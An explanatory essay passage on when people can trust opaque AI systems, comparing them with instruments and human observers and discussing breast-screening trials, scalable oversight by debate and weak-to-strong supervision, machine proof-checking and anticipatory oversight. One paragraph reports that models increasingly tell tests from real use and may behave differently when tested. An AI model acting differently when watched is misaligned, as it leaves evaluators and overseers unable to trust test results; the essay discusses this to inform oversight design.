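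The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who doesn't know every step that affects whether its result is right. He argues that many computer simulations are opaque to everyone, because no person could follow all their steps. In 2018 Durán and Formanek argued that scientists can still be justified in trusting such a process if it reliably gives correct results. They would judge its reliability by evidence such as comparisons with known answers and a record of past successes and failures.

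Outcomes can provide some of this evidence. The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening counted cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, so nobody had to see those cancers in the original mammograms. This is a good way to judge a screening programme, but the follow-up took up to two years, and a radiologist can't use this method to check whether today's clear reading is right. The trial also depended on doctors being able to diagnose the cancers by other means.

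### Where AI differs from an instrument

A microscope that shows the grid correctly will probably show a platelet correctly, because the lenses work the same way for both. But a neural network's accuracy depends on how closely a new image resembles the ones it learned from. A change in the ceiling lights can therefore disrupt an AI system, as the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad warned, and good results on a thousand test images don't guarantee that the system will read an unusual one correctly. Developers also update AI systems, and each update may invalidate earlier tests.

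An instrument's errors are often easy to recognize, as when an image is blurred, but a language model can describe a neuron just as clearly when it is wrong as when it is right.

AI systems may also behave differently when someone tests them. The Safety Report says models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. In this respect, a model may be more like a human observer than an instrument. A microscope can't recognise the grid, but radiologists can tell that they are in a laboratory, and those studied by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers there than at work. Unannounced tests during ordinary work would suit both models and people, as long as the test cases look real.

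The comparison with instruments therefore works best for a system that does one narrow task, changes rarely, and produces results that people can later confirm by other means. Breast-screening software comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, unlike a general-purpose model that describes another model's neurons.

### Letting machines check machines

AI researchers call attempts to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves "scalable oversight". In one method, called debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Margondai and colleagues report that in one set of experiments debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. The debaters had information the judges lacked, and other researchers found that the benefit shrank or disappeared in different settings. In other research, a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger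 one, which reached much but not all of its full ability.

The same arithmetic applies whether a radiologist or another machine checks a machine's work. Models that learned from similar data may well share blind spots, and a machine checker never gets tired but can repeat the same mistake millions of times. Lean's proof-checking program is far more trustworthy because it applies fixed rules and learned nothing from the model whose proofs it checks. But few observations can be checked with fixed rules, and there is no such rule for recognising a faint tumour.

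*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes moving some oversight to before the system acts, in case people can't react effectively while it is running. This would give people time to think, but they could only prepare for failures they had foreseen. They would also still have to design any tests and decide what counts as passing.

How much first-hand skill people need depends on the work. Machines can check the steps of a proof, but mathematicians have to read the theorem. For breast screening, a health service could rely mainly on outcomes and planted test cases, but it would need enough radiologists who can read mammograms unaided to prepare those cases and investigate surprising results. Most of the other readers might need less skill, if the service had shown that it could catch errors without that skill. The case for relying on tests is weakest for interpreting a model's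 neurons, because nobody has a reliable set of correct descriptions to test against. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep interpreting some neurons by hand, even though a model can do it much faster.
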